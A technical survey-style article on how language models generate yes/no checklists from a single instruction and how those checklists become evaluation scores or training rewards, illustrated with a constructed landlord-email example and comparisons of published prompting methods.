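# Generating a checklist from a single instruction with a language model

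## What a generated checklist is and how it becomes a score

In research on language models, a checklist is a set of yes/no questions, written for one instruction, that an evaluator can ask about any response to it. A generated checklist is one that a language model wrote. Researchers count how many questions a model's responses pass, then use the count to compare models or turn it into a reward for training them. Many papers since 2025 instead use the term "rubric", which comes from school grading and also covers graded scales and looser sets of criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the yes/no kind "atomic" rubrics, in which the evaluator decides whether a response does something, not how much.

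A language model called the generator writes the checklist's questions, or items, so that answering "yes" to each means the response meets a requirement. The judge, normally a second language model, answers the items for a given response. A short program can instead check items about something countable, such as length. When the score is used for training, the model being trained is called the policy and the score is its reward.

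### From hand-written questions to generated ones

People wrote the early checklists. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 instructions with 2,250 yes/no questions, an average of 4.5 per instruction. One subject expert wrote each instruction and its questions, a second checked them, and the two worked on them until they agreed that each question was clear and tested a single thing. Marking was strict, so if an instruction called for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one review ran to two sentences, the answer to the question about sentence count was "no".

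Qin and colleagues argued that the extra effort was worthwhile because people agree more about small questions than about overall grades. Three experts rated five models' responses to 50 of the instructions, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then question by question. The researchers converted both sets of ratings into judgments of which of two models did better, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. Agreement was 0.28 for the overall grades and 0.53 for the questions. Part of the gain may have come from the experts seeing the responses a second time when they answered the questions.

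Judging by answering the questions for those 50 instructions took the experts 24 paid hours and cost $1,416. GPT-4 answered the same questions in an hour for $19.40 and matched the experts' majority answer 89 percent of the time. People still wrote the questions by hand, which Qin and colleagues said limited the size of their dataset.

Training needs far more lists than a benchmark does. For *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues paid experts to write lists for a benchmark of 1,645 prompts, but they judged human labeling impractical for training data and fine-tuned a model to write those lists. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had models write lists for some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts to avoid the cost of annotation. Among the methods covered in later sections, TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model with the instruction alone, while RLCF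 (reinforcement learning from checklist feedback) also shows it sample responses. Viswanathan and colleagues introduced RLCF in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) and used it to produce lists for 130,000 instructions, 260 times as many as InFoBench has.

### The running example

One constructed example, which comes from no study, runs through all the sections. A user gives a model this instruction:

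> Write an email of under 150 words to my landlord asking for the broken heating to be fixed by Friday. Mention my daughter's asthma, stay polite and don't threaten legal action.

The reference list, meaning the human-written list against which one would compare a generated one, has nine items.

| Item | Question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Is the response an email to the landlord? | Stated |
| R2 | Is the email under 150 words? | Stated |
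| R3 | Does it ask the landlord to repair the heating? | Stated |
| R4 | Does it name Friday as the deadline? | Stated |
| R5 | Does it mention the daughter's asthma? | Stated |
| R6 | Is it polite? | Stated |
| R7 | Is it free of any threat of legal action? | Stated |
| R8 | Is it free of invented facts? | Implied |
| R9 | Can the user send it as it stands? | Implied |

The first seven items come directly from the instruction. R8 and R9 are what Chen and colleagues call implicit expectations, things users want but never say. An email claiming that the heating failed on Monday fails R8, because the user gave no date. One that opens with "Here is a draft you could use" fails R9. The two items can conflict when the model signs the email, because it does not know the user's name. A made-up name fails R8 and a blank to fill in fails R9, but "Your tenant" passes both.

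Unlike an implied item, an invented item is one that the instruction neither states nor implies. An example is "Does the email offer times when a repairer can visit?" Offering times would be sensible, but a response that leaves them out has still done everything the user asked. Careful people will sometimes disagree about whether an item is implied or invented, such as whether R9 requires a subject line, and no formula settles it.

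### Three scores for one response

Write the checklist as $C = \{q_1, \dots, q_n\}$ and let $a_i(y)$ be 1 if the judge answers "yes" to item $q_i$ for response $y$, and 0 otherwise. The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of items that the response passes:

$$P(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(y)$$

If each item also carries an importance weight $w_i$, which Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library that collects published checklist methods, put between 0 and 100, the weighted pass rate is

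$$W(y) = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, a_i(y)}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

The all-or-nothing score is 1 only if the response passes every item:

$$A(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_i(y)$$

Two emails to the landlord each pass eight of nine items. The first leaves out the Friday deadline, and the second runs to 170 words, twenty too many. Each has a pass rate of 0.89 and an all-or-nothing score of 0. If R2, R6 and R9 each have a weight of 50 and the other six items each have a weight of 100, the total is 750. The email without a deadline then scores 650/750, or 0.87, and the long one scores 700/750, or 0.93. Only the weighted score penalizes the missing deadline more than the extra words, and only because a person or model chose weights that do so. Gunjal and colleagues had the generator label items as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, then set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They found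 fixed weights like these hard to tune.

Some papers give undesirable properties a negative weight instead of wording every item so that "yes" is good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula in which a response earns the absolute value of a negative weight when it avoids the fault. This is equivalent to rewording the item, so "threatens legal action" at −100 has the same effect on the score as R7 at +100.

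Sums and averages of this kind are still the default way to turn judgments into a reward, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). The all-or-nothing score was already in use as a benchmark measure in 2023, when *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues) reported it as the "hard satisfaction rate" beside a "soft" rate that averages over single constraints. The all-or-nothing score falls quickly as lists grow. If a model passed each item with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would pass every item on a nine-item list only 39 percent of the time. In practice, on the harder half of *CFBench* (2024), another instruction-following benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 met 83 percent of the constraints in the average instruction but met every constraint in only 46 percent of instructions.

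*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes the all-or-nothing score as a sparse reward and the pass rate as an ambiguous one. A weak policy may never write a response that passes every item, in which case the all-or-nothing reward is always 0 and carries no information. The pass rate gives partial credit, but it can give the same credit to responses with quite different faults, like the two emails above.

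He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick with each reward separately. Its score on their benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 with the all-or-nothing reward and to 53.6 with the pass rate. They also report 55.7 for an equal mix of the two, but the three category scores they print for the mix average 52.8, so it is unclear whether the mix did better than the pass rate alone. The benchmark counts only responses that pass every item, which favors the all-or-nothing reward in this comparison.

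### One score for a dataset

To score a model on many instructions, Qin and colleagues pooled all the items. Their Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio (DRFR) divides the number of items passed across the dataset by the number of items asked, where instruction $k$ has $n_k$ items:

$$\mathrm{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i} a_{k,i}}{\sum_{k} n_k}$$

Long lists count for more in DRFR than in an average of the pass rates for each instruction. Suppose a model passes eight of the landlord email's nine items and one of three items for a shorter instruction. Its DRFR is 9/12, or 0.75, while the average of its two pass rates is 0.61. In InFoBench, the 248 instructions in the hard set make up half the dataset but have 69 percent of the questions. A DRFR from one paper and an averaged pass rate from another are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same instructions.

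### From score to training signal

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. When a checklist is used, the preferred response is the one with the higher score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a simple classification loss on such pairs is enough to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the other, without a separate reward model. The scores are used only to choose the pairs and rank the two responses in each.

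Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of responses to one instruction from the policy and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative $\hat{A}_i$ less likely. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, sampled 16 responses per prompt.

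Both methods train on differences between responses to the same instruction. If all 16 emails are addressed to the landlord, R1 adds the same amount to every pass rate, and subtracting the mean removes it. If every email fails at least one item, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all 16, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### What makes a good list

Part of Viswanathan and colleagues' definition of a checklist is that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is "yes". This condition implies the first two properties a list should have. First, the list must cover the requirements that matter, so that passing every item guarantees an acceptable response. With only R1 to R7, an email that falsely says the daughter spent last week in hospital would get full marks. InFoBench has such gaps by design, since its questions concentrate on explicit requests and leave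 truthfulness aside. Second, the instruction must entail each item, so that every acceptable response passes. This rules out invented items.

Read literally, the definition requires an all-or-nothing score. Viswanathan and colleagues instead train on a weighted average, which seems a reasonable compromise because an email that fails one item is still a better starting point than one that fails six, even though both are unacceptable by the definition.

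Items should also be objective, so that different judges give the same answer. Judges can check R2 with a word counter. R6 is more subjective, though most people would agree about most emails. Qin and colleagues' own easy set includes an even more subjective question, whether a questionnaire is "helpful" to hotel guests, and they concede that a shared definition of "helpful" is hard to establish.

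An atomic item tests one requirement and can fail while all the others pass. "Does the email ask for the heating repair by Friday?" combines R3 and R4, so a reader can't tell from a "no" which part is missing, and an email that asks for the repair without a date gets no credit for asking. Viswanathan and colleagues want items to be objective and atomic because such items are easier to check. They cite evidence that mistakenly rewarding a bad response often harms training more than failing to reward a good one.

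Redundancy is the opposite fault. Adding "Does the email avoid mentioning lawyers or courts?" to the reference list makes an email that threatens to sue fail two of ten items instead of one of nine. Its pass rate drops from 0.89 to 0.80, though the email has not changed. With a perfect judge, redundancy would not affect the all-or-nothing score, which is 0 either way. Duplicates are common in practice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tagged 11.3 percent of the criteria in its training rubrics as duplicates.

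Finally, a checklist should include items that some responses pass and others fail, because items that every response passes have no effect on training. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in multi-turn conversations, applies a similar criterion when selecting constraints. It tests each constraint in 100 task contexts and keeps it only if every judge finds it satisfiable, non-trivial and non-subjective in at least 70 percent of them.

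This last property can conflict with coverage. Few models would threaten a landlord after the user has told them not to, so R7 may not separate any responses at the start of training, and a filter for informative items would drop it. But the policy changes as it trains, and if sterner emails scored better on the remaining items, only R7 could catch the first legal threat.

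## Writing the list from the instruction alone

The simplest way to get a checklist is to give a language model the instruction and ask for one. Zhou and Tan call this direct generation and define it as a single model call that turns the input into questions. In its basic form, the prompt includes no response or reference answer, so every item has to come from the user's words or from what the model learned about such tasks in training.

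### From template to list

Researchers write one prompt template and reuse it for every instruction. The template describes the task, sets rules for the checklist questions, specifies the output format and leaves a slot for the instruction. For the landlord email, a program would paste the user's two sentences into the slot and send the whole text to the generator.

Cook and colleagues' template for TICK is typical. It asks for yes/no questions in which "yes" means success. The list must cover every criterion directly relevant to the instruction and include only questions that are very clearly relevant. The questions must be worded precisely, which rules out ones like "Is the email good?", and should reuse the instruction's own phrases where possible. The generator must analyze the instruction before writing any questions.

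A program then has to find the questions in the generator's output. TICK puts each item in double square brackets, so the program can extract the bracketed text and discard the analysis. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a method for training on checklist scores, asks for a numbered list and no other text. A prompt from *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) has the model write a short paragraph and then open its list with a fixed phrase, which marks where the program should start reading. Zhou and Tan's library has the model's provider enforce a JSON schema. If the provider doesn't do this, the library uses format instructions and parsing instead.

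Models still sometimes return badly formatted output. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) repeated the request up to three times when an error or a badly formatted answer left them without a list.

The same list applies to every response to an instruction. Dash and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write all their lists before training and kept them fixed, so a mistake in a list would last for the whole run.

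### Four prompts compared

TICK's original template contains rules and worked examples of instructions with their checklists. It ends with a reminder that most lists should have two to eight questions. Cook and colleagues also let the generator include "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain" that the user didn't state.

Furuhashi and colleagues copied TICK's rules almost word for word into their baseline prompt, but left out the examples, the length limits and the mention of generally sensible criteria.

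Dash and colleagues wanted a list for training and worded their prompt more strictly. They asked for an "exhaustive" list that considered edge cases but excluded any question not essential to a completely correct response, even if a "yes" would suggest a better response. They also asked for the items to be ordered from most to least important.

Under the prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, the model must name three to five key factors of a high-quality response and turn each into a question. The factors must be broad enough to fit many different good responses. Of the four prompts, only this one forbids duplicates.

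| Prompt | Number of items | What may go in | Implied requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | Two to eight in most cases | Only what is very clearly relevant | Allowed, as generally sensible criteria |
| Furuhashi and colleagues, baseline | No limit | Only what is very clearly relevant | Not mentioned |
| Dash and colleagues | No limit, "exhaustive" | Only what a completely correct response needs | Only through "edge cases" |
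| *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* | At most five | Key factors of a good response | Not mentioned |

The Soft-SVeRL prompt requires the answer to each question to be "yes" if and only if the response is correct. Read literally, this would exclude "Is the email under 150 words?", since a bad email can be short, and allow only questions that each determine on their own whether the response is correct. The condition makes sense for the list as a whole, and DeepSeek-R1 seems to have applied it that way, because most of its lists have five to eight separate items. The prompt's ordering by importance doesn't affect the method's basic reward, which is the plain pass rate, but it may still lead the generator to write down the main requirements first.

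### What the wording changes

Few researchers have tested the effect of changing one phrase at a time in the prompt. Furuhashi and colleagues came closest. They had GPT-4o write lists in six ways for instructions from two datasets, InFoBench and LLMBar. LLMBar is a set of response pairs in which people have marked the better response. The six ways are a baseline, four variations on it, and one they call Ticking, which uses TICK's template without its worked examples because Cook and colleagues' paper does not give them.

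| Method | Change to the prompt | Items per list on LLMBar, mean (range) | Items per list on InFoBench, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 4.63 (1–19) | 4.90 (2–9) |
| Specify | Take possible answers into account | 5.05 (1–16) | 5.32 (2–9) |
| Length × 0.5 | Write half as many items as the baseline | 2.27 (1–10) | 2.46 (1–4) |
| Length × 1.5 | Write half as many again | 6.98 (2–28) | 7.34 (3–14) |
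| Self-refine | Rate and rewrite the baseline list | 4.62 (1–19) | 4.88 (2–9) |
| Ticking | Use TICK's template without examples | 4.92 (2–10) | 5.30 (3–9) |

**Number of items.** GPT-4o wrote about as many items as the prompt specified. TICK's looser range of two to eight barely changed the average but cut off the extremes. Some lists still had nine or ten items, which the words "in most cases" allow. An instruction does not always contain enough material for a longer list. For a request about being more productive at home, the baseline list included a question about whether the suggestions were clear and could be acted on. The list with 50% more items included one about whether there was guidance on setting goals or prioritizing tasks. Good advice could omit both subjects, so that question looks like an invented item, and a fixed quota probably encourages such questions.

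The Specify prompt adds one rule, which tells the generator to consider what answers the instruction might get. For the task of differentiating 2x² + 5x, the baseline checklist had an item on whether the response applied the power rule correctly to 2x². The Specify checklist had a more specific item, on whether the response reached 4x + 5. A judge can check the second item without doing any calculus, but if GPT-4o had got the derivative wrong when writing it, every correct response would have failed. Open tasks such as the landlord email have no single correct answer, and a generator that writes items for one particular answer may turn its own preferences into requirements.

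**Essential items only.** Nobody seems to have separately tested the effect of asking the model for only essential items, but the existing evidence suggests that a mild request is not enough. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote checklists from the instruction alone. TICK's prompt admits only clearly relevant questions, yet 74 percent of the items generated with it matched nothing on the human lists. Some of those may be sensible questions that the human writers left out. Dash and colleagues use stronger wording but still list spurious items among the common failures of generated lists. Their example is "Is the response engaging?" for a request for three bullet points about Paris.

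Direct generation finds some requirements that the instruction only implies. Among 89 items that brought a judge closer to human ratings, Furuhashi and colleagues classed 51 as focusing on something the question stated and 25 as focusing on something important that it left unstated. The generator has more trouble when the unstated requirement is that the response should not simply do as asked. One user in Zhang and colleagues' data wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human list required the response to notice that the rate was missing and ask for it. The generated list checked the arithmetic, so a response that made up a rate of 3 percent passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

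TICK allows generally sensible criteria in the checklist, which lets the generator add requirements the instruction doesn't state. Some of these may be invented, and the prompt includes no test for telling them from the sensible ones.

**Self-revision.** Under Self-refine, GPT-4o rated each baseline item from 1 to 5, wrote feedback and produced a new list. The new lists had the same average length as the old ones and suited some judges but not others. Zhang and colleagues revised lists over successive rounds and measured how often a judge using them picked the response that people preferred. Accuracy went from 46.7 to 46.4 to 45.7 percent with GPT-4o-mini, and from 58.0 to 58.6 to 58.2 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Sampling more lists did not help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0 percent with four lists and 46.8 percent with 32.

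Self-revision is unlikely to help much, because the model gets no new information about the task and Self-refine doesn't rate items that are missing from the list. It can only rate the items already there, for example by giving a vague one a 2 and some feedback.

The differences between prompts seem modest overall. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite either a plain request for a list or TICK's prompt, and had the same judge score pairs of responses with the resulting lists. Averaged over nine test sets, the preferred response won 70.1 percent of the time with the plain request and 71.0 percent with TICK's prompt. TICK's prompt did better on seven of the nine sets, by up to 4.7 points, but did 5.5 points worse on one of the two sets of mathematics problems.

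### How well TICK's lists worked

Cook and colleagues first tested whether a model could write the kind of checklist a person would. They compared generated lists with human-written ones for the same instructions and found them similar in wording and in number of questions. When a model judged responses by scoring them directly, it agreed exactly with the human preference 46.4 percent of the time. This rose to 52.2 percent when the model answered the questions on a generated checklist instead. Agreement among human raters also rose, from 0.194 to 0.256, when they had the generated questions in front of them.

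These results are from 2024, and later tests with newer models have had mixed results. Zhou and Tan tested their version of TICK on 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard collection of human-labeled preferences. GPT-5-mini wrote the lists and GPT-5 judged the responses. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15. That is a good result, but the test did not compare it with GPT-5 judging without a list.

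RubricBench is much harder, because in many of its 1,147 pairs the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. On this benchmark, TICK's lists raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40.2 to 45.2 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 38.8 to 50.4 percent. Even with these gains, the judges were only about as accurate as random guessing.

A stronger judge may gain nothing from a list it writes itself. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, found that GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 61.1 percent of RubricBench pairs without a list and in 60.3 percent with its own lists, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 55.2 to 59.0 percent. They attribute the limited benefit more to the purpose of such lists than to the model's ability. A generator that sees only the prompt describes a good response in general terms, such as clarity and completeness, and two close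 candidates both fit that description.

This explanation fits RubricBench, where every test is a choice between two plausible responses. It matters less when the responses differ in obvious ways. If half of a policy's emails leave out the asthma, an item that only repeats the instruction is enough to separate them from the rest.

### Six methods and eight judges

Furuhashi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of prompts. Their six methods produced 22,985 items, 21,475 for LLMBar and 1,510 for InFoBench. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

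On LLMBar, the judges picked the better response in each of 885 pairs. On InFoBench, they graded 250 responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these grades with the ones Qin and colleagues' experts had given the same responses. Each judge evaluated each item ten times, with the order of the two responses in a pair swapped half the time. The final choice for each pair was the majority vote, and the final grade for each InFoBench response was the rounded mean of its ten grades.

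When given a checklist, the judge marked each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave its own overall verdict. The researchers did not compute a pass rate, so the experiment tests whether a checklist helps the judge reach a verdict, not whether the share of items passed is a good score.

No method was best throughout. On the pairs, Specify was best for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, Ticking for three other judges, and Self-refine for two more. The two length variants tied for best with the eighth judge. Using no list was the worst option for six of the eight judges, and Self-refine was the worst for GPT-4o.

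Direct scoring gave a different picture. Having no list was never the worst option, and the baseline list was the worst for four judges, GPT-4o among them. A plainly worded checklist thus left those judges further from the experts than they had been without one. (The published table names Length × 1.5 as both best and worst for Gemma 2 27B, so at least one of its entries must be wrong.)

The researchers also tried using checklists only when a judge gave inconsistent results across the ten runs without one, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. For pairs, they counted the votes for the less popular response and used the checklist if the count reached a threshold. At a threshold of three, a 7–3 split gets a checklist but an 8–2 split does not. For direct scores, they applied a threshold to the standard deviation of the ten grades.

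Six methods and eight judges gave 48 cases to test for each dataset. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 pairwise cases and in none of the 48 direct-scoring cases. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B accounted for six of the 20 each, Qwen2.5-7B for five and Qwen2.5-32B for three, while the other four judges had none. Whether selective use helped seems to have depended far more on the judge than on the wording of the prompt. The direct-scoring result is weaker evidence than it looks, since it rests on 250 responses to only 50 instructions.

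### Reasonable items that lower agreement

Furuhashi and colleagues looked for harmful items in the checklists that had moved the verdicts of their smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, clearly away from the human ones. They removed one item at a time and counted it as harmful if the verdict moved closer to the human one without it. By this measure, 3,847 of 9,157 items (42 percent) were harmful on LLMBar, and 599 of 1,472 (41 percent) on InFoBench.

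A rate of about 40 percent is poor evidence that the generator wrote many bad questions. Any change in the result counted, however small, and most removals on LLMBar changed it by less than 0.1. Items with no real effect would count as harmful by chance nearly half the time. The lists were also chosen because they had done badly.

Among the items with large effects, the researchers read 204 of the most harmful and judged 177 of them to be perfectly usable questions. On InFoBench, which has human-written lists, the most harmful generated items were, if anything, more likely than the helpful ones to have a human-written counterpart (75 of 102, compared with 29 of 56).

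Furuhashi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the human ratings rather than to the checklist items. People who grade a response as a whole may not apply the criteria they would write down if asked. If an expert gives a 5 to a charming letter that runs far over its word limit, a question about the limit will move the judge's score away from the expert's, even though the question is right. The experts' grades are noisy, with a reported correlation of 0.353 on InFoBench's easy set and 0.519 on its hard set.

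The other explanation is that the judge used the items badly. A model with 7 billion parameters can answer a valid question wrongly. It can also answer correctly but then lower the overall grade too much for one small failure, because the list drew attention to it. Comparing the judge's answers on matched items with the experts' answers, which InFoBench includes, would help separate the two explanations.

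Both are probably true to some degree, but some outside evidence supports the second. When Zhang and colleagues gave a stronger judge, Gemini 3 Flash, human-written lists in TICK's format, it agreed with human preferences in 83.0 percent of pairs, against 56.4 percent with no list. Valid items can evidently raise agreement a great deal when the judge can use them, at least on pairs chosen so that first impressions mislead.

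### The list for the landlord email

Here is a constructed example of what direct generation might produce for the landlord email.

| Item | Question | Compared with the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Is the response an email to the landlord? | Matches R1 |
| G2 | Is the email under 150 words? | Matches R2 |
| G3 | Does it ask for the broken heating to be fixed? | Matches R3 |
| G4 | Does it give Friday as the deadline? | Matches R4 |
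| G5 | Does it mention the daughter's asthma? | Matches R5 |
| G6 | Is the email polite? | Matches R6 |
| G7 | Does it avoid threatening legal action? | Matches R7 |
| G8 | Is the tone of the email courteous? | Repeats G6 |
| G9 | Does the email thank the landlord? | Invented |

The first seven items follow the instruction closely, and a generator could easily write them by reusing the user's phrases. G8 is the sort of item a model adds about tone in general after it has already covered "stay polite". G9 describes something many polite emails do, but an email can be polite without it.

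The list is missing R8 and R9, so the email with the false hospital stay would again get full marks if it thanks the landlord. A truthful email that does everything the user wanted but doesn't thank the landlord would pass only eight items.

Other wordings would fix some of these problems. A ban on duplicates targets items like G8, and a strict "essential only" rule targets items like G9. TICK's limit of eight would usually force the generator to drop one item, but it might drop G7 instead of G8. None of the four prompts mentions invented facts or readiness to send. The phrases "edge cases" or "generally sensible criteria" might lead a model to R8, though the second could just as easily lead it to G9.

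Viswanathan and colleagues warn in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* that lists written directly from an instruction risk repeating it item by item. Few people would think to ask the model to leave out its own introduction to an email until they had seen a response that included one.

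## Writing the list with sample responses in view

Users don't mention faults they never expected, such as a chatty opening line, invented details or a drift into another topic. In response-informed generation, the generator reads one or more responses along with the instruction and can turn their faults into checklist items. Viswanathan and colleagues define a requirement as any aspect of an instruction whose absence makes a response fail, so collecting failed responses is a way of finding requirements.

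Furuhashi and colleagues tested a prompt called Specify, which had the generator consider what responses an instruction might get. Real responses can contain faults the generator would not have predicted. Here are four invented responses to the landlord instruction, each with a checklist item it might lead to.

| Sample | What stands out | Likely item | Compared with the reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
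| A | Gives no deadline | Does the email name Friday as the deadline? | Matches R4 |
| B | Opens with "Here is a draft you could use" | Can the user send it as it stands? | Matches R9 |
| C | Says the daughter spent last week in hospital | Is it free of invented facts? | Matches R8 |
| D | Meets all nine requirements and offers times for a repair visit | Does the email offer times when a repairer can visit? | Invented |

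Sample A adds little, because the deadline is already in the instruction. Samples B and C supply the two items that the directly generated list lacked. Sample D is the best of the four emails but leads to the worst item, because the sample doesn't indicate whether the offer of times helps make the email good or is just something this writer happened to add.

### Types of generator

Zhou and Tan sort the published methods into five types, two of which write a separate list for each instruction. The direct type uses the instruction and can also use a reference answer. The contrastive type derives items from the differences between good and bad responses. It can generate these responses, usually with weaker models, or use pairs in which someone has already marked the better response.

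The remaining types of generator write one list for a whole dataset. An inductive generator starts from reviewers' comments, a deductive one from dimensions of quality that experts defined, and an interactive one from records of people and models thinking aloud as they evaluate. Their lists have to fit every instruction in the dataset, so they can't include details from a single instruction, such as the asthma or the Friday deadline.

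Direct methods that use a reference answer resemble contrastive methods in that a checklist item can come from the answer as well as from the user's instruction.

### RLCF's candidate-based method

Viswanathan and colleagues took their instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They left out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They then generated candidate responses with four versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The range of model sizes produced responses of varying quality.

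Next, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of all the ways the candidates might fail and gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers did this for 130,000 instructions and added one fixed item, about relevance and tone, to every list.

One published list is for a user who asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of physical coordination, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. Only the first item, with a weight of 100, restates the question. The others require the text to flow logically (90), cover several effects (80), leave out irrelevant information (75) and be concise (75). The user mentioned none of these. They seem aimed at mistakes that small models make, which is what the method should produce. The requirement to be concise is debatable, though, because someone asking that question might well want a long answer.

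The generator may have seen more than the instruction and the candidates. In a footnote about a different set of lists, Viswanathan and colleagues say that, unlike with the WildChat lists, they did not use "any ground truth or output from other models". Zhou and Tan's library marks both the direct and the candidate-based versions of RLCF as using a reference answer, and has a separate candidate-only version. RLCF's direct lists may therefore have drawn on information that TICK's lists did not.

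### How the two kinds of list compared

To compare the methods, Viswanathan and colleagues had the same 72B model write both kinds of list for all 500 InFoBench instructions. GPT-4o rated every list without being told which method had produced it. The researchers also rated the lists for the first 50 instructions of the easy set. In the table, naturalness means that the instruction entails the items, and comprehensiveness is what other papers call coverage.

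| Measure (percent) | Human raters, direct | Human raters, candidate-based | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Atomicity | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objectiveness | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Naturalness | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |

Both the human and GPT-4o ratings favor the candidate-based lists overall. The human ratings split 28 to 19, with three undecided, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's split of 256 to 203 would occur by chance much less often.

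The two methods differ most in the human raters' atomicity scores. GPT-4o scored them almost equally on atomicity, but it gave both nearly full marks, even though the human raters had judged about a third of the direct lists for the easy instructions not atomic enough. Its scoring was probably too lenient to detect a difference.

Comprehensiveness matters most to the argument for showing responses. Human raters found the candidate-based lists more comprehensive, while GPT-4o found them less comprehensive. Viswanathan and colleagues write that the two evaluations agree in direction, but they don't on this measure. The round percentages suggest that raters marked comprehensiveness once per list. If so, the human result reflects a difference of four lists out of 50, and GPT-4o's a difference of 22 out of 500.

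The human raters and GPT-4o may disagree partly because they judged different instructions. The human raters saw only easy ones, while half of GPT-4o's came from the hard set, where each instruction contains more explicit requests. A list that repeats the instruction line by line covers these requests well, but a list written to catch failures might omit a request that every candidate response met. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens, though it would be easy to count the explicit requests that each kind of list misses.

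Candidate-based lists scored slightly lower on naturalness in both evaluations, as one would expect, since some of their items come from the candidates and not from the instruction.

Zhou and Tan compared the methods by how well their lists separated good responses from bad. Of 100 RewardBench pairs, candidate-based lists scored the preferred response higher in 70, lower in 16 and the same in 14. TICK's lists scored it higher in 75. The average gap in score between the two responses was also smaller with candidate-based lists, at 0.23 against 0.29 for TICK's.

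A difference of five pairs in 100 is too small to show that direct generation is better. The two methods also differed in more than their inputs, because TICK has its own prompt and counts items equally while RLCF weights them. Still, the test does not support the idea that candidates make a list better at telling responses apart. In a second test, Zhou and Tan used checklists to score authors' replies to 100 peer reviews from a machine learning conference. The correlation between the pass rate and the reviewer's rating of the paper was again slightly higher for direct lists (0.25) than for contrastive ones (0.22).

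Seeing responses should help more on pairs in which both responses already do what the user literally asked, but neither test singled those out.

### One reference answer

A reference answer gives the generator an example of success instead of failure. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a checklist so that a small, cheap model could replace an expensive judge. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) summarizes the method as writing yes/no items and then reweighting them to produce a final score. Zhou and Tan's version gives the generator a reference answer and factors the judge's confidence in each "yes" or "no" into the score.

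Reference answers suit small judges because they let the generator put facts into the items, such as the correct derivative in the earlier calculus example. If the reference is correct, the generator doesn't have to work out those facts, so it is less likely to put a mistake in the list.

Gunjal and colleagues generated their lists with reference answers in view. GPT-4o wrote the medical lists and o3-mini the scientific ones, each with 7 to 20 items. The reference answers came from existing datasets and stood in for expert judgment. The researchers wanted every item to be self-contained, so that a judge without specialist knowledge could decide whether a response met it.

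They also measured what the reference answer contributed. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward, using 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested each trained model on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall grade | 23.9 |
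| Judge's overall grade after comparison with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated list, written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Generated list, written with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written list | 34.8 |

Generating the lists with a reference answer in view raised the score by 3.9 points. Turning the answer into a list also helped, because showing the judge the same kind of reference directly gave a score 4.2 points lower. In the three runs with lists, the judge read the whole list and gave one grade from 1 to 10, so we can't tell from the table how well a pass rate would have done.

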